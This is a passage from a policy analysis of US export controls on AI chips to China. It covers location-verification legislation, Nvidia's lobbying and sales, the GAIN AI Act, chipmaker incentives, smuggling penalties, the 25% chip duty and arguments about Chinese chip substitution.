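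The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents this choice as an advantage because audits can cover sites without an internet connection. That is a good reason to allow audits at those sites, but it does not explain why an ordinary cloud company should be allowed to choose an audit instead of a continuous check. The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can go wrong.

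The bill's effect would depend largely on how strictly the Commerce Department wrote the rules. Under the June text, the department would recommend suitable mechanisms to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue final ones within a year. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 18 July, 16 September and 20 December 2027. The duty applies only "to the extent consistent with" the department's own recommendations, so an administration that wanted a weak rule could start by recommending weak mechanisms.

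The later text is also weaker in less obvious ways. Cotton's bill required licence holders to report credible information that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The June version says only that the final rule "may" require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's status. Cotton's bill also told officials to study ways of checking what chips are doing and of altering illegally acquired chips. The June version drops both topics from its list, although officials could still study them under a general clause.

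It also says that nothing in the law directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (limiting a chip to a certain area) or physical changes to hardware. This does not quite ban them, since the department could require stronger mechanisms after a later study, and a future administration might claim that this power includes limits on use. But that claim would face a serious legal challenge, because Congress would have made clear that it did not expect such limits.

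The department could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Officials would have to conclude that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that ordinary export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. These conditions are demanding, but the officials who would judge whether they were met all work for the president. The act would therefore make it hard to abolish verification entirely, though an administration could still keep it weak.

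### Who runs the system

Even if chips report their location, officials may not act on the reports. Suppose a million chips report once a day and 0.1% of the checks fail for innocent reasons, such as a network fault. BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a day. It would need software to identify suspicious patterns and investigators to follow them up, and an administration that did not want to act could give it too few investigators. The June text does not require BIS to tell Congress how many checks fail, so members might not notice that failures were going uninvestigated.

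Verification also does not prevent sales that the government has chosen to allow. If BIS had licensed a chip for Tencent, a report from that chip in China would only confirm that the licence had worked as intended. Expiring licences would let a later administration reverse such a decision, but they might also make the first administration more willing to sell, since officials could say that they could always stop renewing. The June text already calls for the department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

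Whoever controls the cryptographic keys has a lot of influence. Nvidia issues the keys in its chips and runs the servers that estimate their location, so a system based on Fleet Intelligence relies on the seller to help police its own customers. BIS could run those servers itself or have an independent auditor run them. Foreign buyers might accept an auditor more readily than an American government agency, particularly if the system recorded only a pass or fail and not how they used the chips.

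The keys matter even more for usage licences, because whoever can sign a licence decides which data centres may operate. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips. An attack that stopped the authority from issuing licences could shut down legitimate data centres around the world. Governments could reduce the risk of theft or abuse by requiring several parties to sign each licence, such as the United States and the country where the chips are. But the host country could then block renewals over an unrelated dispute. Governments would face the same trade-off if they used this hardware to verify a treaty.

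Perfect protection against tampering is probably unrealistic. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave reliable evidence, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. That is a sensible engineering standard, but a broken seal matters only if an inspector sees it and a government is willing to impose a penalty.

### The dispute over backdoors

Governments that buy American chips may see a verification feature as a means of surveillance or sabotage. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden functions that give an outsider access or control, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the agency published no evidence that the H20 had one. The Chinese government also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it had a commercial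 reason to raise the alarm.

Nvidia responded within days with a blog post opposing both kill switches and backdoors. The company argued that a permanent, built-in control would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to attack in hardware that hospitals, banks and other essential services use. It compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read private messages and that researchers found had security flaws. Nvidia accepted that owners can find or erase their phones remotely, but said that optional software under the user's control differed from a hidden function in hardware.

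The argument is strong against a secret kill switch but much weaker against location checks, which do not need the power to change how a chip works. Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence reports location and cannot disable anything. Any extra software could introduce a security flaw, but open code and independent testing can reduce that risk. Nvidia's distinction about user control also creates a problem, because a smuggler can turn off any check that the user controls. To work against smugglers, a check must be compulsory, and someone other than the owner must be able to tell when it has stopped working.

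Suspicion of tracked American chips matters most outside China. Chinese companies that refuse these chips have less American compute, which is what the controls aim for. But a government in Southeast Asia or the Gulf that refuses them because it fears Washington may turn to Huawei or rely more on untracked older chips. Buyers could probably accept a check that shows only which country a chip is in. A licence that Washington must renew every 90 days would be much harder to accept, because it would give an American president power over their data centres in any trade dispute.

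Longer licences would reduce that fear but would also let smuggled chips work for longer. A one-year licence could give a smuggler almost a year's use of a stolen cluster, enough time to train a large model.

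## The case for changing what chipmakers gain and lose

Statutes, agreements with allies and tracking requirements all leave chipmakers with a reason to want looser rules. When a control costs a large company billions of dollars in sales, the company can afford to lobby against it year after year. The public may gain from slower proliferation, but few people follow export rules or hire lobbyists. Supporters of changing chipmakers' incentives therefore argue that a control will last only if chipmakers lose less by obeying it or more by undermining it.

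### Nvidia's stake and its lobbying

Nvidia spent $90,000 on federal lobbying in 2022, the year the first chip controls took effect, and nearly $5 million in 2025. Its team of lobbyists grew from four to 34 over the same period. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* takes these figures from federal filings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose board includes Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spent another $1.8 million in 2025. The controls probably don't explain the whole increase in Nvidia's spending, because the company also grew enormously and came to have other business in Washington. But its lobbying intensified after BIS tightened the rules in December 2024.

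The filings leave out some of Nvidia's influence. Anonymous sources told CBS News that Teter sometimes called the Commerce Secretary and the head of BIS several times a day. Nvidia says he engages in "respectful back-and-forth". The company also reportedly gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom, five times what it disclosed spending on lobbying for 2025. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the gift came months before the H200 approval, according to The Business Times. The timing doesn't prove that Nvidia received the approval in return for the gift.

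President Trump has also taken a personal interest in who runs Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 over his personal conduct. The board said it would not reinstate him, but it reversed that decision 11 days later. Trump said he had "convinced" the directors, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*.

The Chinese market was worth far more to Nvidia than the company spent on lobbying. China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and 24% of AMD's, according to American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*. The table shows Nvidia's sales since 2024 of restricted chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200.

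| Quarter ending | Sales to China | Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s before BIS required a licence | $44.1 billion |
| July 2025 | No H20s | $46.7 billion |
| October 2025 | Very few H20s | $57.0 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips | $115.8 billion |
| January 2027 (forecast) | No data-centre processors | About $130 billion |

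The April 2025 licence requirement was especially expensive for Nvidia, which could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and supplies it had already agreed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). BIS began granting licences again that summer, but Huang said large orders "never materialised", which he blamed on geopolitics and Chinese competition (Computer Weekly, *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*).

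H200 sales also depended on Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived in August 2026 and that Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland. Sales then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, before Nvidia stopped shipping. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt.

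That $2.4 billion was only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. But Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives a forecast company-wide gross margin of 71–72%. At that margin, and before any payment to the US government, $2.4 billion in quarterly sales would earn back Nvidia's entire 2025 lobbying budget in less than seven hours. The China business could therefore shrink much further and still be worth lobbying for.

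### How demand changes the cost of a ban

A ban costs a chipmaker much less when other customers want the same chips. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and a Chinese company would pay $25,000 for it. If chips are scarce, the maker can sell it to someone else for perhaps $24,000, so the ban costs $1,000. If nobody else wants the chip, the maker loses the full margin of $15,000. For 100,000 chips, the ban would cost $100 million in the first case and $1.5 billion in the second. If the maker has already built chips it can't sell, it loses the production cost too.

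Recent conditions have been closer to the first case. In November 2025 Huang said "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025), and the company's revenue doubled over the following year even though China bought little. The H20 was different because Nvidia had designed it for China and had few other buyers. Nvidia sold some of its H20 stock elsewhere, but that added only $180 million to revenue in the following quarter (Fortune, 2025).

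Nvidia lobbied in late 2025 even though chips were in short supply, probably because it was thinking about later years. A chip that sells out today may be hard to sell if demand falls, and Chinese developers who learn to use Huawei's processors may not return. Huang also argues that America needs those developers on its technology, which is a claim about national leverage, separate from Nvidia's profits.

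Chip controls may be hardest to sustain politically when the AI boom slows. Chipmakers would have unsold stock and unhappy shareholders, and China would be an obvious place to find customers. The present shortage makes this a good time to adopt a ban, but support for one now is little evidence that Congress would keep it in a slump.

### How the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate and then disappeared

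The GAIN AI Act was the main attempt to give other American companies a direct interest in the controls. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the Senate passed a version in early October 2025. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for chips.

But the House left the measure out of its own defence bill, so the final negotiators could drop it without a separate vote in either chamber. On 3 December Huang met President Trump, then the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Some senators called the discussion productive, while John Kennedy remained sceptical about selling advanced chips to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The White House also lobbied against the measure, and the final bill omitted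 it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that Huang called the decision "wise" and the measure "even more detrimental to the United States" than the Diffusion Rule. President Trump approved H200 sales the same month.

Exactly a year later, Huang told the same committee that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. His figure is close to the total Nvidia disclosed for all its lobbying in 2025, but how much of that went towards stopping GAIN is unknown. Huang said that he did not recall calling the bill detrimental and did not know its details, according to Eastland.

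The January 2026 rule kept a weaker form of the idea, a certification that H200 sales will not delay American orders, but it gives American customers no right to buy the chips first. Banks was still promoting GAIN as a separate bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act later became his main effort.

### A right of first refusal for American buyers

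The amendment, printed in Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have worked through licence applications. Before selling advanced chips to a company in China or another covered country, a chipmaker would have had to publish the price and quantity. Americans would then have had at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the chipmaker would have had to give them priority.

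The applicant would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, did not expect the sale to cause one and was not offering foreign buyers a better deal than American buyers. BIS would have refused any application without these certifications. The thresholds were low enough to cover chips like the H20, and the amendment was not limited to data-centre chips.

In theory, the act should cost a chipmaker much less than a ban. If an American buyer takes the chips, the chipmaker gets the same price it would have got anyway. If no American buyer wants them, BIS can license the sale to China. Nvidia said the act was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers. If that is true, Nvidia would rarely have had to give up a sale.

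The Brookings Institution's *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that the procedure itself would do the damage. A buyer who knew that someone else could take the deal at the last minute would offer less, and foreign competitors could use the published prices to undercut American companies. Brookings also expected officials to second-guess chipmakers' honest forecasts of whether a sale would create a backlog within 12 months, a test in the version of the bill it examined. The answer might depend on a factory that the chipmaker did not control. Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but both supported the bill.

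Banks and Warren had already answered in the amendment that demand far exceeded supply, that Americans were waiting many months for chips and that production for China took up factory capacity Americans needed. They also wanted BIS to refuse licences for the most powerful chips, so a lower price in China would not have troubled them much. Their answer addresses the complaint about Chinese buyers better than the one about forecasts. Addressing the latter would require a clearer definition of a backlog.

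It is also uncertain how many American buyers would have used the right. Brookings quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, saying in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power rather than chips. A company in that position has no reason to buy chips that a Chinese customer has ordered. American Action Forum points out that start-ups and universities mostly can't afford the chips, and a right to buy them at full price would not change that. The largest cloud companies would probably have gained most.

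The act's more basic weakness as a way to slow proliferation was that it would have held back chips only while American buyers wanted them. In a slump, when chipmakers would most want Chinese customers, few American buyers would have claimed the chips, so they could have gone to China. GAIN would have been easier for chipmakers to accept than a flat ban partly because it restricted less.

### Easier exports to allies and for secure chips

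Governments can also make up for chipmakers' lost sales in China by making it easier to sell elsewhere, for example by issuing export licences faster. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold about $105 billion of data-centre products outside China. A 2.3% rise in those sales would have matched all its sales of Hopper chips in China. Faster licensing would not increase sales while chipmakers were already selling all they could make, but it might when demand was weaker.

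The GAIN amendment included an offer of this kind. Its new licence requirement would not have applied to exports to countries in three BIS groups, which include most American allies. Singapore is also in one of the groups, and the Megaspeed investigation there shows the danger of granting easier treatment by country alone. The same danger exists in allied countries, where a smuggler would look for a respectable buyer.

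A licence exemption for chips with security features would be better targeted. Suppose BIS waived its new licence requirement for exports to countries such as Malaysia when an independent auditor regularly used those features to confirm the chips' location. A chipmaker that built in good verification could deliver sooner than competitors without it, which would give it a commercial reason to improve the feature and to defend the exemption in Washington, since its competitors would gain if the government ended the scheme.

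The reward would depend on BIS setting a demanding standard. Once an exemption was worth billions, chipmakers would lobby for BIS to accept cheaper and weaker features. BIS could reduce that risk by suspending the exemption for any company that could not account for, say, 1% of its chips. The exemption should also not cover sales in China, because the concern there is the buyer rather than the chip's location.

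Companies' views of these measures depend on what they sell. Microsoft supported GAIN, but tracking rules could hurt it and OpenAI because both are trying to build data centres abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Quick approval for verified chips might keep such companies from joining Nvidia in opposition.

### Guaranteed purchases

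A purchase commitment would deal directly with a slump in sales. The government, or a group of allied governments, would promise to buy some of the chips that a new control left unsold. The chips could go to public research centres, which often can't afford their own.

If such a promise had covered Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 chip in April 2025, the company would have had much less reason to press for renewed sales. But that sum is ten times the annual budget the administration requested for BIS. It would also be hard to defend paying it to a company that has since reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion.

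Full compensation would also create a bad incentive, because if the government insured Nvidia against the next change in the limits, the company could design more chips like the H20 at no risk. A commitment would therefore work better if it covered only general-purpose chips, paid less than the market price and applied only when demand was weak. Chipmakers would still lose money from the control, but they would lose less in the years when they would otherwise fight it hardest.

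### Penalties and rewards for informants

For smugglers, the comparison is between the profit from a diverted chip and the expected punishment. Suppose, as an illustration, that diversion earns $20,000 a chip and that the authorities catch 5% of it. A penalty deters a smuggler who cares only about money if

chance of being caught × penalty > profit from diversion

so the penalty must exceed $20,000 ÷ 0.05 = $400,000 a chip. If the authorities also confiscate the profit when they catch someone, the figure falls only to $380,000.

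American law allows large penalties, though often not large enough to deter smuggling. Under ECRA, the maximum civil penalty for a violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a smuggler sells 1,000 chips for $45,000 each in one transaction, and BIS treats it as one violation, the maximum is $90 million, or $90,000 a chip. That would deter the smuggler only if the chance of being caught were above 22%. Individuals also face up to 20 years in prison, which adds a good deal to the deterrent, but only for those whom American authorities can arrest.

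Higher penalties alone may achieve little, because a front company with no assets can't pay $90,000 a chip, let alone $400,000. Detection matters more. If the authorities caught a quarter of diversions, the penalty would need to exceed only $80,000 a chip, which existing law already allows in this example.

Whistleblower rewards are a cheap way to catch more export violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, already pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. At the same rates, a $90 million export penalty would bring an informant $9–27 million. Moving servers takes drivers, technicians and accountants, and any of them might report a violation for that much money. But a share of a penalty is worthless if the penalty can't be collected, so BIS would need a fund that could also pay fixed rewards. It would also have to protect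 informants in countries where reporting an employer is dangerous.

None of this necessarily changes what a chipmaker gains. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether the buyer installs it in Singapore or secretly sends it to Shanghai, and it faces a penalty mainly if it knew, or avoided finding out, where the chip was going. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang testified that Teter put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no sell" list in June 2025. Five months later, Huang said publicly that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He told senators that his statements were truthful and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

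Whatever investigators conclude about that case, penalizing a company for what it knows can discourage it from finding out more. Rewarding it for accounting for its chips would encourage it to find out. So would requiring it to report every customer it drops over suspected diversion, since other suppliers and BIS would then hear about those customers too.

### The government's share of the sales

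The Trump administration changed incentives in a different way when it said in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, including the H20. No regulation set out how they would pay. Fortune (2025) reported that Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors the government had an "expectation" of receiving 15%, and that the company warned any such request might expose it to lawsuits. Nvidia later reported only about $60 million of H20 revenue under the new licences, so the government's share would have been about $9 million.

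The arrangement faced two legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was really a tax. ECRA also bars fees in connection with licence applications. The administration could answer that Nvidia volunteered to pay, but a payment is hard to call voluntary if a company can't get a licence without it.

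When President Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, he raised the government's share to 25% and said it would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. This time the government found a more secure way to collect its share. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the administration required those bound for China to pass through the United States for laboratory testing. A proclamation of 14 January 2026 then imposed a 25% import duty on them. The proclamation exempts chips imported for American data centres, so the duty falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported.

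Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but they cannot reclaim the 25% chip tariff, as Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) explains. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* says an import tariff is unlikely to face the same legal scrutiny as taking a direct share of export sales. That is probably right, though a challenger could argue that the duty is effectively an export tax. The most likely challenger would be a chipmaker, and suing would put the licences it wants at risk.

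The duty reduces what a chipmaker gains from looser rules. On the illustrative $25,000 chip with a $15,000 margin, it would take $6,250 and leave the maker $8,750. But the money goes to the government that decides whether to allow the sale, so refusing a licence would mean lost revenue for the Treasury as well as for Nvidia. If the duty had applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's Chinese sales in the quarter to October 2026, it would have raised $600 million, more than BIS's requested budget for the whole year.

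This revenue probably mattered less to the H200 decision than the trade relationship with China did, and even $600 million a quarter is tiny beside federal spending. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had presented the 15% deal as a model for other companies, and in November 2026 he also said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Nothing shows that the revenue influenced his view. The larger harm may be to the government's credibility. If Washington asks a Dutch minister to give up sales for the sake of security, the minister can point out that Washington charges 25% for permission to sell.

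To discourage sales, a government could set the duty high enough to take chipmakers' whole profit margin. Chipmakers would then have little reason to lobby for licences, but the Treasury would have more reason to grant them. Giving the revenue to BIS would be worse, because the agency's budget would grow with the exports it approved.

### Nvidia's measures of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's board created a committee to oversee national security and export controls. On 30 November the company announced a chief compliance officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security, and said it would require foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking tool. It also backed legislation to give the new remote access rule a firm legal basis, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

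The timing suggests that Nvidia feared Congress. Huang was to appear before House committees the next day, and negotiators were settling the chip provisions of the defence bill. Two months earlier, Nvidia and AMD had reportedly asked the administration to get the AI OVERWATCH language removed or changed and to seek changes to the Chip Security Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, wondered how much of the new board committee was "theater". Huang gave another explanation at the Senate hearing, saying he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

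Nvidia's commercial interests had also changed. It expected no data-centre revenue from China, so it was giving up little there. Tracking and screening now also help it meet the November rule's customer checks and so keep its business in Southeast Asia. A credit-rating agency had warned of a possible downgrade, partly because of the diversion allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Most of these incentives to comply came from regulation, investigations or bad publicity within the previous few weeks.

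The details also suggest that the new incentives have limited effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told neoclouds to limit Chinese companies to 49% of their customers. If that means 49% of capacity, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the number at which the BIS rule requires a licence. Nvidia also originally planned for its compliance officer to report to a board committee, but the officer will now report to Huang and the board. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) relays a concern raised by Reuters that this concentrates power in the chief executive.

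Fear of legislation therefore seems the better explanation, though Nvidia's temporary lack of Chinese sales seems to have contributed. If Congress lost interest, demand weakened and Beijing let its companies order freely again, Nvidia would be weighing its voluntary safeguards against billions of dollars of possible sales.

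## The case against locking the controls in

Making a control hard to remove helps only if the control is good. Nvidia, David Sacks while he advised the White House on AI, and some trade specialists and business groups have argued that broad chip controls hurt the United States more than they hurt China. If they are right, a statute would only prolong the damage. They make four arguments: that sales keep foreign developers dependent on American technology, that the revenue pays for research, that a ban makes China build its own chips sooner, and that a president needs controls to bargain with. Events in 2025 and 2026 have tested all four and supported some much more than others.

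### Keeping developers on American chips

Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform. Switching to another maker means rewriting and retesting code, so developers who start with Nvidia tend to stay. Sacks wanted officials to ask whether every control helped the "American tech stack" (American chips and the software that runs on them) dominate the world. He worried that in five years developing countries might be using Huawei's computers and DeepSeek's models instead, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell.

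The argument holds for China only if Chinese companies want American chips, Beijing lets them buy the chips, and Washington can gain something from their dependence.

Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200 chips is strong. By December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to Business Day's *China blocks Nvidia’s H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026). By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier, a person familiar with the market told Reuters, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

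But Beijing has mostly refused to let companies buy the chips. It had already effectively blocked the H20 from about August 2025. In January 2026, in the same week that BIS formally approved the H200, Chinese customs officers told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Other officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. Beijing relaxed a little in July, planning to let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a temporary way to relieve a shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers caught up.

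By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, although their American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 each, according to James. CNA also reports, citing two anonymous sources, that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $27,000 each the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold yet, or the sources may have overestimated. Either way, Beijing did more than Washington in 2026 to limit how many H200s legally reached the mainland.

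Even if Beijing relented, dependence would give Washington leverage only if it could credibly threaten to cut off supply. Chips keep working after delivery, so a cutoff would stop a Chinese company from expanding but would not take away the chips it had. The threat also becomes less credible as sales grow, because chipmakers have more to lose and will lobby harder against a cutoff. Washington stopped sales in 2022, 2023 and 2025, so Chinese buyers expect it to do so again. Huawei's Eric Xu admits that the company's chips are less powerful than imported ones but stresses that their supply is guaranteed, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

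Renting out chips would provide better leverage than selling them, since an American cloud company can close a customer's account the same day. Anyone who wants to use customers' dependence as leverage should therefore prefer renting, though the November 2026 rule now restricts large rentals abroad.

Sacks's worry about markets outside China is a better objection to broad rules than to a lasting ban on sales to China. The Diffusion Rule limited sales to most of the world, and the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. A law against selling B200s to Chinese companies would not stop Nvidia from selling them to Brazilian ones. Huawei also cannot take over these markets yet. Xu said that the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China and had no plans for now to expand abroad, though it supplies a few foreign customers.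 At the end of 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

A ban on the best chips might not end Chinese developers' dependence on CUDA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with current American rules. If Beijing allows those orders, many Chinese developers will keep writing software for Nvidia's chips.

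### How much research Chinese sales would fund

Chipmakers argue that sales in China pay for the research that keeps America ahead. This counts against a ban only if losing those sales would make the companies do less research.

This is hard to believe of Nvidia at present. Its $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 would have earned about $1.7 billion at its forecast gross margin, or $1.1 billion after the 25% duty. Nvidia's total profit that quarter, after research spending, was $65.3 billion, about five times its research and development budget of $12.9 billion for the whole year to January 2025.

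A fully open Chinese market would be worth far more. On the same assumptions, selling 2 million H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $54 billion and leave about $25 billion after production costs and the duty, nearly twice that research budget. But Nvidia did not have 2 million to sell, and while chips are scarce, it can use the same factory capacity for customers elsewhere.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be 10–14% of data-centre revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the backlog of orders was so large that the rule would not affect total revenue. If she is right, the rule will not reduce Nvidia's research budget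 while the backlog lasts.

The argument is stronger for companies that depend more on China and have less money to spare, such as AMD and ASML. It would also be stronger for Nvidia in a slump, and a law meant to last ten years will probably have to survive one.

CSIS adds that the controls have made American engineers spend time designing worse chips for foreign markets, which Howell calls "innovation in reverse". The A800, H800 and H20 are fair examples, but Nvidia designed them to fit limits that BIS kept changing. A limit that stayed the same would require fewer redesigns, so this complaint supports stable rules at least as much as loose ones.

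### Whether denial speeds Chinese substitution

The most serious argument is that a ban helps Huawei. Companies that would have bought from Nvidia have to buy Chinese chips instead, which gives Huawei money for its next chip and users who find the faults in its software. A permanent ban would protect Huawei from Nvidia's competition indefinitely. Xu told Huawei's annual conference in 2025 that export controls and supply problems had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. CSIS calls the general problem "designing out", in which China and others eventually develop products that contain no American technology and so fall outside American controls.

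Rising Chinese output alone does not prove this. The ban would have to cause the rise, the extra Chinese chips would have to outweigh the American chips China goes without, and lifting the ban would have to slow the Chinese effort.

China's output of AI chips is certainly rising. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports, citing the Chinese news site Guancha, that China acquired about 4 million AI chips in 2025. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them and AMD 160,000. Chinese makers together supplied about 1.6 million, including 812,000 from Huawei and 265,000 from Alibaba's chip unit. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026 and their share of the domestic market to reach nearly 90%. In December 2025 it had forecast a share of about 50%.

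But a market share can also rise because the market shrinks. If Chinese output grew by 83%, from 1.64 million chips to 3 million, and made up 90% of the market, the whole market would be about 3.3 million chips, a sixth fewer than in 2025. This estimate is rough because it combines two firms' figures, which may not cover the same chips. Computing power would probably fall by a larger share than the number of chips, because most Chinese chips are weaker than the Nvidia ones they replace.

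In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese AI practitioners described Huawei's processors as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Huawei partly compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into "super-nodes" that work as one machine. These can outperform Nvidia's GB200 racks but use more electricity. Huawei claims to have deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes built from its 910C chip, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

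DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, equal to about a fifth of Huawei's AI chip shipments in 2025. Yet Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models. Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage.

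Manufacturing remains the main constraint. SMIC's revenue was $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, but that figure reflects price rises and includes many chips unrelated to AI. High-bandwidth memory may be a tighter limit. Huawei had bought a large stock from Samsung and is switching to its own designs, while CXMT was still preparing to make a recent type, HBM3, in late 2026. American or allied controls cover both memory and chipmaking tools, so the controls restrain Chinese production while increasing demand for it.

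Huawei plans a new generation of chips every year from 2027 to 2029, each about twice as powerful as the last. If it succeeds, its best chip in 2029 will be about eight times as powerful as its current one. Nvidia's chips are improving too. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. Huawei could therefore make much better chips and still be as far behind Nvidia as it is now.

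Beijing's wish to do without American chips predates the controls. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014 and set targets for domestic production in the Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before BIS restricted AI chip sales to the whole country. More recently, Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington had allowed their sale, which is hard to explain if American sales would make China relax its efforts to replace American chips.

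Still, the critics are partly right, because the controls have probably sped up China's work on software for its own chips. ServerNews, relaying a report in The Register, links Beijing's urgent push for domestic chips to the American decision to stop H20 sales in April 2025. It also reports that Huawei's chip-design arm thinks CUDA has become much less of an obstacle in the past 18 months, and DeepSeek has released tools to help other developers use Ascend chips. But so far China seems to have less computing power than it would have had with free access to Nvidia's chips, and the tripling of H200 server prices suggests a severe shortage, even if Beijing is responsible for part of it.

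Stopping and restarting sales may be the worst policy. Each stop gives Chinese companies a reason to develop alternatives, and when sales resume, those companies can use American chips until the alternatives are ready. Someone who takes the substitution argument seriously could reasonably want steady sales or a steady ban, but not a policy that changes every few months.

### What Washington has gained by trading controls away

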